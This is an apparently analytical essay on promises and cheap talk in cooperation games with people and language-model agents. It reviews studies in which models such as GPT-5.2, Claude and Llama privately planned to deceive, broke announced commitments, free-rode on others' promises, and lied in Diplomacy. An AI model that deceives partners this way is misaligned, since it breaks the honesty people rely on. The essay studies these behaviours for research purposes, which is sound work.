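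The two answers also imply different explanations for the original failure to cooperate. If chat works through content, the gap in cooperation between a menu and chat comes from agents who lacked something the menu couldn't express, and the experimenter should read the transcripts for reasons or plans to add to the menu. If chat works through authorship, some of the gap comes from agents who would have broken a pre-written promise but kept one they wrote themselves. Their failure to cooperate without communication was partly deliberate, and clearer instructions wouldn't have helped them.

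An experimenter can test for this by copying messages exactly. One set of agents writes freely, and each message then goes to a new sender, who has to send it unchanged to a new partner. Every message appears once from its author and once from someone else, so differences in wording and selection cancel out, which they don't when senders choose from a list of ten. The experimenter can separately vary whether receivers know who wrote the message. If cooperation falls only when receivers know that the sender didn't write it, the effect comes from the receiver's trust, but if it falls even when they don't know, the effect comes from the sender's willingness to keep the promise.

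Giving new senders messages copied from the first set creates another problem, because a sender who has no choice about the message hasn't really promised anything. Letting new senders withhold the message would restore some of that choice. But the experimenter would then be comparing people who chose to send a message with everyone who wrote one in the first set, and these groups may already differ in honesty.

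### Whether authorship could matter to a language model

The explanations for people rely on guilt, self-image or a dislike of lying. The Shanghai researchers, for instance, cite Chou (2015), who found in seven experiments that electronic signatures deter dishonesty less than handwritten ones because they evoke a weaker sense of the signer's presence. We can ask whether authorship affects a language model's play without settling whether the model has anything like these feelings, because the way a model works limits how authorship could affect it.

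A language model chooses each action based on the text in its context (its instructions and everything written since), with some randomness from sampling. Suppose a model writes "I'll hunt stag, you have my word" and then chooses an action. If an experimenter pastes that sentence into the same place in a fresh copy's context, marked as the copy's own message, and the two contexts are otherwise identical, both copies have the same probability of hunting stag. Whether the model actually wrote the sentence makes no difference, because it keeps no memory of writing it beyond the text itself.

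*Apparent* authorship could still matter. A model has learned from much human writing in which people stand by what they have said, so it may treat a message marked as its own differently from one that the instructions describe as assigned. In Shi and colleagues' fishing game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to take its assigned announcement for its own but broke it anyway, so apparent authorship did not make it keep its word in that case.

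Writing a message can also leave other text in the model's context, such as a private plan. Before writing its message, a model may reason "I'll say stag so that they commit, then take the hare". The model may follow this plan if it stays in the context, but if the software removes it before the model acts, the model sees only its promise to play stag. Two agents that wrote identical messages could therefore behave differently because of what the software kept, and an experimenter comparing self-written with assigned messages might mistake this difference for an effect of authorship.

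Effort matters even less to a model sending the message, since it can produce a paragraph almost as easily as a menu entry. But a model receiving the message may have learned to trust long, personal messages more than bare ones, as Bradley's receivers trusted costly promises, even though length is no sign of effort when a model wrote the message.

An experimenter can study authorship in language models by separately changing the words, the label that says who wrote them, and the private reasoning that remains in view. People can't forget having written a promise, so experiments on people need different senders for each version. With a model, the experimenter can run the same agent on the same words under every label and measure how much each label changes its play.

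## How far the cause of a failure can be read from the words

Messages can change how agents play, and an experimenter can also read them for clues to why the agents failed to cooperate. Open chat gives the experimenter far more to read than a menu does, but the extra text helps with diagnosis only if agents that fail for different reasons write different things.

### A worked example

An experimenter can use Bayes' rule to measure how much a message adds. They give each possible cause a starting probability, multiply it by the chance that an agent failing for that reason would do what this agent did, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The probabilities in this example are invented.

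Suppose the experimenter at first considers miscoordination (the agent distrusts its partners), deliberate conflict (it prefers not to cooperate) and confusion equally likely. An agent then announces cooperation but doesn't cooperate. The experimenter estimates that 15% of distrustful agents, 60% of agents who prefer not to cooperate and 25% of confused agents would do this. Because the three causes started out equally likely and these figures add up to 100%, they are also the new probabilities of the causes. A menu provides no further evidence about the cause.

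In open chat, the agent also wrote "I doubt you will follow through". The experimenter estimates that 60% of distrustful agents would write this, 20% of conflicted ones and 10% of confused ones. Multiplying the probability of each type before this message by these estimates gives 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Dividing each product by their total, 0.235, gives the third row of the table.

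| What the experimenter knows | Miscoordination | Deliberate conflict | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The agent announced cooperation and didn't cooperate | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| It also wrote the sentence | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| It wrote the sentence, but 60% of conflicted agents would too | 19% | 76% | 5% |
| It could have written the sentence (at the original rates) and didn't | 8% | 63% | 29% |

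At the original rates, a distrustful agent is three times as likely as a conflicted one to write the sentence, so reading it triples the odds of miscoordination against conflict, from 1:4 after the menu to 3:4. If conflicted agents write it as often as distrustful ones, the odds stay at 1:4 and the sentence only helps to rule out confusion. A page of similar complaints wouldn't change the odds either, unless the two kinds of agent wrote it at different rates.

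Conflicted agents have good reasons to say they doubt their partner will cooperate. The partner may cooperate to prove them wrong, which benefits a defector. Doubt is also a more respectable excuse than greed. If the experimenter adds this statement to a menu, conflicted agents that would never have thought of the excuse might choose it.

To estimate these rates, the experimenter needs agents whose problem is clear from the game itself, such as trustees who cheat in trust games. A trustee needs no reassurance about the investor, so one who cheats is either unwilling to cooperate or confused. Messages from these trustees show how unwilling or confused people write.

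### Promises as evidence about the sender

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) measured how well people can judge one another from a conversation. Pairs of students in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each earned €8 if both cooperated and €4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned €12 and the other player earned nothing. Each pair met under one of four conditions, and afterwards each player estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the partner was to have cooperated.

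| Meeting | Players who cooperated | Average estimate for cooperators minus average estimate for defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ten silent seconds, after choosing | 21% | 6 |
| Ten silent seconds, before choosing | 24% | 2 |
| Two minutes of talk before choosing, without promises | 43% | 16 |
| Two minutes of free talk before choosing | 77% | 37 |

The last column would be 0 if players were guessing and 100 if they could judge perfectly. Seeing the partner's face did not help. Talking without promises helped a little, though the result misses the usual significance level (p = 0.066), and free talk helped considerably. In the third condition, players could not say anything that would turn out to be a lie under either choice, but they could discuss the game, their studies or what would be fair.

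The players' estimates of whether their partner would cooperate also help diagnose the failures, perhaps more than the conversations do. In every condition, almost nobody cooperated when they thought the partner very unlikely to do so, and almost everybody did when they were nearly sure the partner would. Many of the 79% who defected after no conversation would therefore have cooperated with a partner they trusted, so their failure was miscoordination, even though the printed payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. The players gave their final estimates after choosing, so some defectors may have reported low expectations to justify themselves. But He and colleagues point out that this wouldn't explain why the estimates matched what partners had done.

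He and colleagues used this relationship to split the effect of free talk in two. For each player who had talked freely, they looked up how often people with the same expectation cooperated in the other three conditions. This predicted a cooperation rate of 62.4%, and the actual rate was 14.6 percentage points higher. They attribute those points to the binding effect of promises, and the remaining 41 or so points of the 56-point rise to players recognising whether their partners were cooperative. Promises contribute to both parts, because they also help players judge their partners.

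The researchers recorded the conversations and had four assistants note who made a promise. Of the 61 players who promised in the free conversations, 54 cooperated, compared with 3 of the 13 who made no promise. A promise was therefore evidence of cooperation, but the lack of one was much stronger evidence of defection. Ten of the 17 defectors made no promise, compared with 3 of the 57 cooperators, so a defector was about 11 times as likely as a cooperator not to promise.

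Written promises are weaker evidence. In *Promises as Commitments*, Ismayilov and Potters (2012) ran Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game with students in Tilburg and delivered only half of the trustees' messages. The table compares how often cooperators and non-cooperators made promises in these experiments. The last row is an estimate from the published percentages for the printed promise.

| Experiment | Cooperators who promised | Non-cooperators who promised | How many times likelier a promise is from a cooperator |
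|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, free conversation | 54 of 57 (95%) | 7 of 17 (41%) | 2.3 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg, own words | 18 of 28 (64%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 1.5 |
| Ismayilov and Potters, own words | 34 of 45 (76%) | 36 of 63 (57%) | 1.3 |
| The same trust game, printed promise | About 89% | About 80% | 1.1 |

Most trustees of both kinds sent the printed promise, so an experimenter could learn almost nothing from it. The groups are small and the experiments used different people, but the results fall in the order one would expect if a promise is more informative when the sender has to think of it.

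Ismayilov and Potters tested whether making a promise changes how the person who makes it behaves. Before choosing, trustees learned whether their message had reached the investor. Among those whose messages had not been delivered, 14 of the 36 who had made a promise cooperated (39%), compared with 2 of the 18 who had made none (11%). These promises could not have affected any investor, so the researchers concluded that people feel bound by giving their word.

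Ismayilov and Potters later changed their minds about whether promises make people trustworthy. People who promise would also cooperate more if promises had no effect and cooperative people simply made more of them. To separate the two explanations, they ran the game again and let trustees send messages but not promises. If promises made people trustworthy, cooperation should have fallen, and it didn't. In *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2015), they conclude that cooperators are just more likely than others to send promises. This counts against Vanberg's finding that people keep promises because they made them. It also makes promises better evidence of what the sender was like beforehand, since a promise that changed its sender would reveal less about that.

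In Amsterdam, by contrast, banning promises reduced cooperation from 77% to 43%. This may be because the games differed. Each player in the prisoner's dilemma wanted to know whether the other would cooperate, which a trustee doesn't need to know, and the ban removed the clearest way to find out.

A promise is much weaker evidence if the other player asked for it. Ismayilov and Potters (2017), in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, let the investor write first in 84 pairs and allowed only the trustee to write in another 31. In the first group, 73% of investors asked for a promise or for cooperation, and 95% of trustees promised in return. Yet only 44% of these trustees cooperated, compared with 50% when only trustees could write, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Investors trusted promises they had asked for more than voluntary ones, although trustees were no more likely to keep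 them.

A menu that requires every agent to announce an action is like an investor who always asks. An experimenter who wants announcements to separate willing from unwilling agents should at least let agents stay silent and record which ones do.

Even a promise that someone volunteers shows only a tendency to cooperate. Charness and Dufwenberg published all the messages from their experiment alongside each trustee's choice. In one session, a trustee who wrote "I'll choose roll" cooperated and another who wrote "I will choose roll" cheated. Trustees also broke longer promises. One who cheated had copied out the payoffs, marked the outcome to be avoided, promised twice and added that cooperating was good karma.

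### Hedges, mistakes and reasons

If broken promises often look like kept ones, an experimenter might learn more from how people avoid promising. Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, studied a television game show in which contestants talked to each other and then played a variant of the prisoner's dilemma for large sums. They started from the idea that people who plan to defect but dislike lying prefer statements they can later interpret as true. They therefore classified each statement by whether it was conditional and whether it was explicit, rather than by whether it was a promise. The invented examples below apply this to the stag hunt.

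| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "I will hunt stag." | "I'll hunt stag if you're honest with me." |
| Implicit | "Stag is the only sensible choice." | "If we trust each other, we'll both eat well." |

Contestants whose statements were conditional or implicit were less likely to cooperate. Someone who says explicitly and unconditionally that they will hunt stag has lied if they hunt hare, while a conditional or implicit statement leaves a way out. A menu offers only explicit, unconditional statements, so some agents that would hedge in chat will probably admit that they won't cooperate.

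An honest but distrustful agent would also hedge. "I'll hunt stag if you do" describes the position of every agent that fails through miscoordination. On the television show, defectors hedged more often than cooperators, but the result doesn't distinguish greedy defectors from those afraid of being cheated. In the Amsterdam conversations, the four assistants split evenly over whether 12 players had made a promise, and 11 of those 12 cooperated. Unclear wording was not a sign of defection there, but this is only indirect evidence about hedges, because readers can also disagree about statements that aren't conditional.

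Confusion may be easier to read from the words, because people rarely have a reason to fake it. One trustee in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment wrote that they would not cooperate "at first" but would do so every time after that, until the investor had caught up. This trustee had apparently not understood that the game was played only once. The researchers classified the message as empty talk because it contained no promise, which suited their question. But for diagnosing why cooperation fails, it is one of the most informative messages they collected, and a printed promise or a blank sheet could not have shown the trustee's confusion.

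Other apparent mistakes are harder to interpret. A trustee who went on to cheat had written that there was no point in cheating, because it would give "you and me less profit". This is wrong if it means that each player would earn less, since the trustee earns $14 by cheating and $10 by cooperating, but right if it refers to the pair's total, which is $14 after cheating and $20 on average otherwise. The first reading suggests that the trustee was confused, and the second that the trustee understood the game and used a true statement to mislead. The decision to cheat favours the second reading, because a trustee who believed that cheating would earn them less would have had no reason to do it.

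These problems arise because the reader of the message is also the person whom the sender might want to deceive. Burchardi and Penczynski (2014) instead used messages to a teammate as a record of how people reason. In a stag hunt, each hunter could be a team of two people who choose an action together. Teammates would earn the same amount, so each would want to give the other their real reasons. "They'll never go for stag, take the hare" would be much better evidence of distrust if sent to a teammate than if sent to the opponent. The teammates could still both be wrong about their own motives, and players who have to justify a choice may think about it more carefully than players who don't. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a private plan, which no one else in the game reads.

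### Numbers and sentences about a hidden fact

Experimenters can't observe motives directly, but they can check messages about a number against the number itself. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) compared the two formats this way with 74 participants in Pittsburgh. In each round, a sender saw a random target between −100 and 100 and sent a message to a receiver, who then picked a number in the same range. The receiver earned 320 points minus the distance between the choice and the target. The sender earned 320 points minus the distance between the choice and a higher number, which was the target plus 80 in the first 15 rounds and the target plus 40 in the last 15. If the target was 10 in a late round, the receiver wanted to choose 10 and the sender wanted the receiver to choose 50.

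In theory, receivers should learn very little. When the gap is 80, the receiver has reason to doubt any claim the sender wants believed, so the receiver should ignore all messages and choose 0, the average target. When the gap is 40, the sender can credibly reveal only whether the target is below −80. In earlier experiments, senders revealed more than this but exaggerated by adding to the true number.

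Minozzi and Woon suspected that the format was responsible. Experimenters usually make senders pick a number, so a sender can't easily write "somewhere above −80". Minozzi and Woon gave some senders a slider and others an empty text box. The text messages were more informative, although they had expected the reverse, as the theory predicts. The correlation between the target and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers.

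Senders exaggerated in both formats. The figures below come from a statistical model that Minozzi and Woon fitted to the messages that contained a number. A completely honest sender would have 0 in the third column and 1 in the fourth.

| Gap between ideal choices | Format | Average message when the target is 0 | Rise in the message for each 1-point rise in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Slider | 63 | 0.16 |
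| 80 | Text | 46 | 0.63 |
| 40 | Slider | 58 | 0.63 |
| 40 | Text | 29 | 0.87 |

Restricting messages to numbers therefore does not create the exaggeration, and a result from a menu is not suspect merely because senders overstated their case. But numbers in text messages were a better guide to the truth than numbers on the slider. When the gap was larger, slider messages barely rose with the target.

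The freedom to avoid giving a number may explain the difference. About 72% of text messages were precise, 13% were vague ("a medium positive number"), 4% gave a range, and 11% contained nothing relevant, such as a remark about rainy days. Senders who wanted to hide the target could leave out the number, so those who gave a precise one had chosen to. Minozzi and Woon similarly explain that a precise message means more when the sender could have been vague. Voluntary promises are more informative than printed ones for the same reason.

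The evidence is limited despite the 1,110 messages, because only three groups used each format and each person played 30 rounds. The researchers avoided simple significance tests on the correlations for this reason. The model also leaves out text messages without a number, so it compares all the slider messages with a selected subset of the text messages. The earnings are another reason for caution, because text significantly increased senders' earnings when the gap was 80, but the increase for receivers was too small to distinguish from zero.

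### Recovering promises from chat

To calculate a keep rate from chat, an experimenter first has to find the promises. Researchers have tried to automate this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately, then submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. A player who promises to support an ally's attack can attack the ally instead.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, studied Cicero, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy against people. They trained a parser to convert messages into structured descriptions of the moves mentioned. They counted a broken commitment when a player's message committed them to a move that didn't appear in their final orders. In 24 games, Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages, and people broke commitments to one another in 1.5% of theirs.

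In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments the parser flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. One reason for the errors is that players rarely spell out their moves in full. Of 8,878 passages that annotators had labelled to train the parser, only 598 contained complete information about a move, and about half contained no intended move at all. The parser also couldn't handle promises that weren't about moves. One player, as Italy, agreed to an alliance with Turkey without meaning to honour it, and the parser missed the deception because the message named no move.

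Extracting only the promises from chat gives the experimenter announcements that can be counted, as a menu would. But it discards the doubts, excuses and alliances that were the reason to allow chat, and it adds errors that a menu wouldn't have.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked the human players to label their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies. Players told each other 45 lies and suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages they received from other people, but only five of the suspected messages were lies. Choosing 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies. These players knew the game and expected deception, so an experimenter should not assume that reading a transcript closely will reveal which promises are false.

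Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, replaced the parser with language models. Their software lets ordinary language models play the full game, including the negotiations. They tracked the promises of four models, each of which played France in eight games. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o read the messages and sorted any promises into four types. Another copy compared each promise with the next set of orders and decided whether the player had kept it. The table shows the percentage of each type judged broken.

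| Model | Defence (such as not attacking) | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The four models' average rates of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini to 51.2% for Kimi. These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises. They are also hard to compare with each other, because each model chose what to promise. Nearly half of Kimi's promises were about joint attacks, a type of promise that all four models usually broke, while Gemini most often promised neutrality (about 42% of its promises). If Gemini had made Kimi's mix of promises and still broken each type as often as it did, its overall rate would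 have been about 40%.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit their freedom and broke those. Mistakes could explain some of the same pattern. An agent can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but it has to write a correct order to support another unit. The models often got these orders wrong, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders overall. The researchers counted a failure to provide promised support as a broken promise, whether it was a mistake or a deliberate betrayal. A model could also break a promise because it had left it out of its summary of the negotiations. The instructions warned models that they would have to rely on this summary when they wrote their orders, because they would not see the full negotiations.

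The rate of broken promises also depends on how strictly the judge defines a promise. Its instructions included phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, so a model that suggested an attack, received no answer and sensibly dropped the idea could be counted as breaking a promise.

Duffy and colleagues checked the judging by comparing three judges on 50 messages. The judges agreed on 84%, but much of that agreement would have happened by chance, since most messages probably received the same verdict. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.5, meaning that the judges achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. All three judges were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so they may make the same mistakes.

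The earlier example shows how much such errors weaken the evidence. Suppose a judge detects the sentence about doubt in 80% of the messages that contain it, and wrongly reports it in 20% of the others. A report of doubt is then 1.75 times as likely for a distrustful agent as for a conflicted one, down from three times with a perfect reader. After a broken announcement and a report of doubt, the probabilities are 25% for miscoordination, 56% for deliberate conflict and 19% for confusion, compared with 38%, 51% and 11% for a perfect reader. The agent's messages are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

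Such errors weaken the evidence without favouring any one cause. Mistaking a failed support order for a betrayal is worse, because a judge that does this mostly misjudges confused agents, making them look unwilling. An experimenter can check for this by having people who know the game's rules read a sample of the supposed betrayals, and by counting separately those in which the agent tried to keep its promise but wrote an invalid order.

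## Whether a language model's announcement shows what it plans

When agents choose their announcements from a menu, it is easy to count how often they then act differently. This count helps explain a failure to cooperate only if an announcement means much the same thing to every agent and there is one likely reason for not following it. Recent experiments with language models cast doubt on both conditions.

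### Plan, announcement and action

Shi and colleagues could not tell whether models had planned to break the announcements in their one-shot study, because the researchers had written those announcements themselves. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the agents write their own and recorded what each agent intended beforehand. Groups of five played the same six games, now for ten rounds, and each round had three stages:

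1. Each agent writes a private plan, which names the action it intends to take and gives its reasoning in two or three sentences.
2. The agents speak in a fixed order. Each names an action and adds a message in its own words, after seeing what earlier speakers announced.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses its real action.

After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The next round's planning prompt included these ratings. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model played each game 20 times with copies of itself, which gives 1,000 decisions for each model and game.

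The researchers classify each decision by comparing the plan with the announcement, and the announcement with the action. The table applies their four labels to invented examples from the stag hunt.

| Label | Private plan | Announcement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully honest | Stag | Stag | Stag |
| Intended deceptive | Hare | Stag | Stag |
| Impulsive deviation | Stag | Stag | Hare |
| Premeditated deception | Hare | Stag | Hare |

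They then calculate a premeditation rate, which is the share of broken announcements that had already departed from the plan:

premeditation rate = (decisions where action ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) ÷ (decisions where action ≠ announcement)

In the volunteering game, 1.3% of GPT-5.2's decisions were premeditated deceptions and 27.9% were impulsive deviations. Its premeditation rate is therefore 1.3 ÷ (1.3 + 27.9), or about 4.5%.

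The comparisons can't fully establish the motives that these labels imply. Agents speak in turn, so one that planned to hunt hare may hear two others announce stag, change its mind, announce stag and hunt it. The scheme calls this agent "intended deceptive", though it didn't try to deceive anyone. The researchers also say they don't count a break as premeditated if the action matches neither the plan nor the announcement, but their formula doesn't quite match this. An agent that plans to contribute 0 tokens, announces 5 and contributes 2 meets the formula's conditions. This conflict can arise only in the three games where agents choose numbers.

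The next table shows how often each model broke its announcements and, after the slash, the premeditation rate, calculated from the published shares of each label.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (splitting a bill) | 96.7% / >99% | 26.7% / 98% | 98.4% / >99% |
| Bar | 49.3% / 32% | 36.6% / 74% | 98.6% / 100% |
| Fishing | 74.2% / 54% | 53.8% / 89% | 10.1% / 28% |
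| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% / 4.5% | 61.9% / 44% | 65.7% / 87% |
| Common fund | 25.5% / 92% | 19.8% / 92% | 87.6% / 95% |
| Effort | 15.3% / 76% | 0% / – | 25.0% / 75% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in one game and 15.3% in another, so an experimenter can't assume that a model will keep its word as often in one game as in the next. Over all 18 combinations, about 79% of broken announcements already differed from the plan when the agents made them. This share was above 90% where agents broke their word most often, but much lower elsewhere.

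The Volunteer's Dilemma shows why an agent might break its word without having planned to. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5. If at least one agent does, volunteers earn nothing and the others earn $1 each. An agent that has promised to volunteer may then hear another agent promise too, and if it trusts that promise, it does better to stay out. If every agent reasons this way, nobody volunteers. In the first round, about 98% of the agents in the 20 Llama groups announced that they would volunteer, but none did.

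GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round of this game and 38% by the sixth. Shi and colleagues interpret the increase as learning to free-ride. "Impulsive" seems the wrong label for agents that wait to hear the announcements and then take advantage of them. An experimenter would also need to know whether each break helped or hurt the others, because an agent can announce that it will stay out and then volunteer.

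### Broken announcements that helped and kept ones that didn't

The Diner's Dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma for five players who split the bill equally. Each diner values the expensive dish at $10 and the cheap one at $5, and the dishes cost $8 and $2. Ordering the expensive dish raises a diner's enjoyment by $5 and its share of the bill by $1.20, so the diner gains $3.80 whatever the others do, but each of the other four pays $1.20 more. Each diner ends up with $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

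GPT-5.2 agents typically announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while Llama agents did the reverse. GPT-5.2 kept 3.3% of its announcements and Llama 1.6%, so an experimenter who looked only at keep rates would conclude that both groups were hostile, and Llama slightly more so. But the Llama agents earned an average of $2.99, almost the most a group can achieve, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned $2.00.

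A broken announcement is harmful if it leaves the others worse off than if the sender had kept it. Each time GPT-5.2 broke a "cheap" announcement, it cost every other diner $1.20, and each time Llama broke an "expensive" one, it saved them $1.20. Under the one-shot study's categories, GPT-5.2's breaks were selfish and Llama's were altruistic.

It is hard to see what Llama gained from its announcements, since a diner wants the others to order cheap, and telling them that it will order expensive gives them no reason to. Llama's private plans show that it intended all along to order cheap, but they don't settle the question, because the category "premeditated deception" covers both its behaviour and GPT-5.2's. The agents' own ratings were no better as a guide. Llama agents rated one another 1.07 out of 5 on average, although nearly all of them had cooperated in every round. The scale defined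 1 as a player who "will definitely defect/lie", which combines defecting with lying.

The effort game shows the opposite problem. Each agent earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own, so if all five choose the maximum effort of 5, each earns 5.

| Model and game | Announcements kept | Average payoff | Payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Diner's Dilemma | 1.6% | 2.99 | 3.00 |
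| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 3.3% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.2, effort game | 84.7% | 0.62 | 5.00 |
| Claude, effort game | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

GPT-5.2 agents mostly did what they announced in the effort game but still earned little. In the fourth round, they kept 99% of their announcements and earned an average of 0.64, so they must have been announcing very low efforts and then making them. No GPT-5.2 agent earned more than 3 in any round. Every agent would prefer that all of them make high efforts, so miscoordination or confusion is a more likely explanation than deliberate conflict. What the agents announced is better evidence of this than how often they kept their announcements.

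A change in the keep rate over time can be just as misleading. In the common-fund game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. The average payoff in this game is 5 plus half the average contribution. Claude's payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its agents went from contributing nothing to contributing about 2 of their 5 tokens. GPT-5.2's payoff ended at 5.03, so its agents contributed almost nothing and had just stopped announcing that they would contribute.

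### When different models hear the same announcement

Shi and colleagues also put one or two agents of one model in a group with agents of another. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that spoke first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned $0.82 a round, compared with $2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Llama earned even less when it spoke last, $0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −$0.10 among Claude agents.

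The researchers attribute this to the models interpreting announcements differently. In their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and responds by cooperating, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk. If that is right, giving every agent a menu with identical wording doesn't ensure that they understand it the same way.

The published averages support this account better for GPT-5.2 than for Claude. When four partners all order expensive, Llama earns $2 by doing the same and loses $1.80 by ordering cheap, so its average of $0.82 among GPT-5.2 agents means that it ordered cheap in about 31% of rounds. The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap about 79% of the time. Llama's order matched a given GPT-5.2 agent's announcement 52% of the time, which is about the highest match rate possible given those two percentages, so Llama must have ordered cheap almost only when its partners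 had announced cheap. This is what the researchers' explanation predicts, although Llama still ordered expensive after most of the cheap announcements.

When grouped with Claude agents, Llama ordered cheap in about 52% of rounds. The Claude agents almost always ordered expensive and broke only 14% of their announcements, so they had usually told Llama the truth. Roughly three quarters of Llama's cheap orders must have come after a partner had truthfully announced an expensive order. Too much trust in announcements can't explain those orders. Llama may have been inclined to order cheap whatever it heard, as it did in groups of its own copies, or it may have misjudged the payoffs.

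The explanation has other problems. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned more ($4.38 against $1.53), which the mismatch does not predict. Shi and colleagues also describe the payoff gaps in the bar game as small, but their full results include a gap of $8.51, when one Claude agent played with four Llama agents. The Llama agents almost always stayed home, which pays nothing, and left the bar uncrowded for Claude, so this gap doesn't suggest exploitation. A payoff gap alone therefore doesn't show that one side took advantage of the other's trust.

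Claude and GPT-5.2 had no such gap with each other in the Diner's Dilemma. In the first round, both announced cheap about 90% of the time but ordered expensive. By the fourth round, both announced expensive and ordered it. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, and each earned $2 throughout. They came to agree on what an announcement meant, but they cooperated no more than before.

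### What private reasoning adds

A plan can reveal that an agent intended to break its word, but to diagnose a failure, an experimenter also needs to know why. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, recorded agents' reasons alongside their public messages. In each period, two agents choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The payoffs rank as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection, so an agent does worst if it does nothing while its partner attacks. But the agents don't know how many periods there will be, so lasting peace may be worth more than a single successful attack.

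GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games in each condition. Without messages, 52 of the 80 games (65%) ended in war, compared with 34 of 80 (42.5%) when agents could post public messages.

Some of the reasons help to separate fear from greed. In one game, GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Such an agent might have held back if it had been sure of its partner, which points to miscoordination. But in a version with three agents, GPT-5 gave both motives, explaining that attacking would earn the best outcome if the others were peaceful and avoid the worst if they weren't. An agent with both motives would attack even a partner it trusted. An experimenter who coded this explanation only as caution would choose the wrong remedy.

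How much private reasoning adds to chat depends on how frank the agents are in public. Of GPT-5's public messages, 48.6% openly argued for attacking or for striking first. In those cases, the experimenter could have learned the motive from the messages alone, and even a menu would have recorded an honest announcement of attack. Private reasoning is more useful when an agent promises peace and attacks anyway. In 27 of the 34 wars with messages, only one agent attacked at the start, and an experimenter could compare that agent's message with its reasoning.

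Agents wrote their message and chose their action in the same reply, and their partners saw the message only in later periods, so no agent had read a message when it made its first choice. Of the 52 wars without messages, 51 began in the first period, as did 33 of the 34 with messages. The drop from 51 to 33 therefore can't come from what partners said. More likely, agents behaved differently because they knew that a partner would read their words, or because they expected to be able to talk later. Their private reasoning fits this explanation, since references to trust and signalling rose from 5.1% of entries without messages to 14.0% with them.

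Chupilkin sorted the private entries by recurring phrases. In the games without messages, 27.9% of entries fell into the category of precaution or pre-emption. Judging by the length of the games, agents should have written about 666 entries, so around 186 were in this category. But agents attacked only 79 times, so most of these entries did not lead to an attack. The phrases show that an agent considered the danger of being attacked, but they are a poor guide to whether it would attack first.

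### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Shi and colleagues warn that a model's private plan is also generated text and may not reflect the computation behind its choice. They call their measure self-reported premeditation and ask readers not to treat their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems. Chupilkin similarly describes the private logs as "generated text produced under experimental instructions" and sees their value in how systematically they change with the conditions of the game.

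In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) tested separately whether poker-playing agents do what they say they have decided and whether that decision follows from their reasoning. Poker let Wang compare each decision with a fixed rule based on the chance of winning. When the models stated their decision on a labelled line, it differed from their action 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a simple program tried to find the decision in free text instead, the apparent mismatch was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, mainly because the reasoning mentioned several possible actions and the program often picked the wrong one.

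This supports the way Shi and colleagues collected plans, since they asked for the intended action separately from the reasoning. It is weaker evidence that plans predict actions in their repeated games, because Wang's agents stated a decision and acted on it in one reply, whereas an agent in the repeated games hears from four others between stating a plan and acting.

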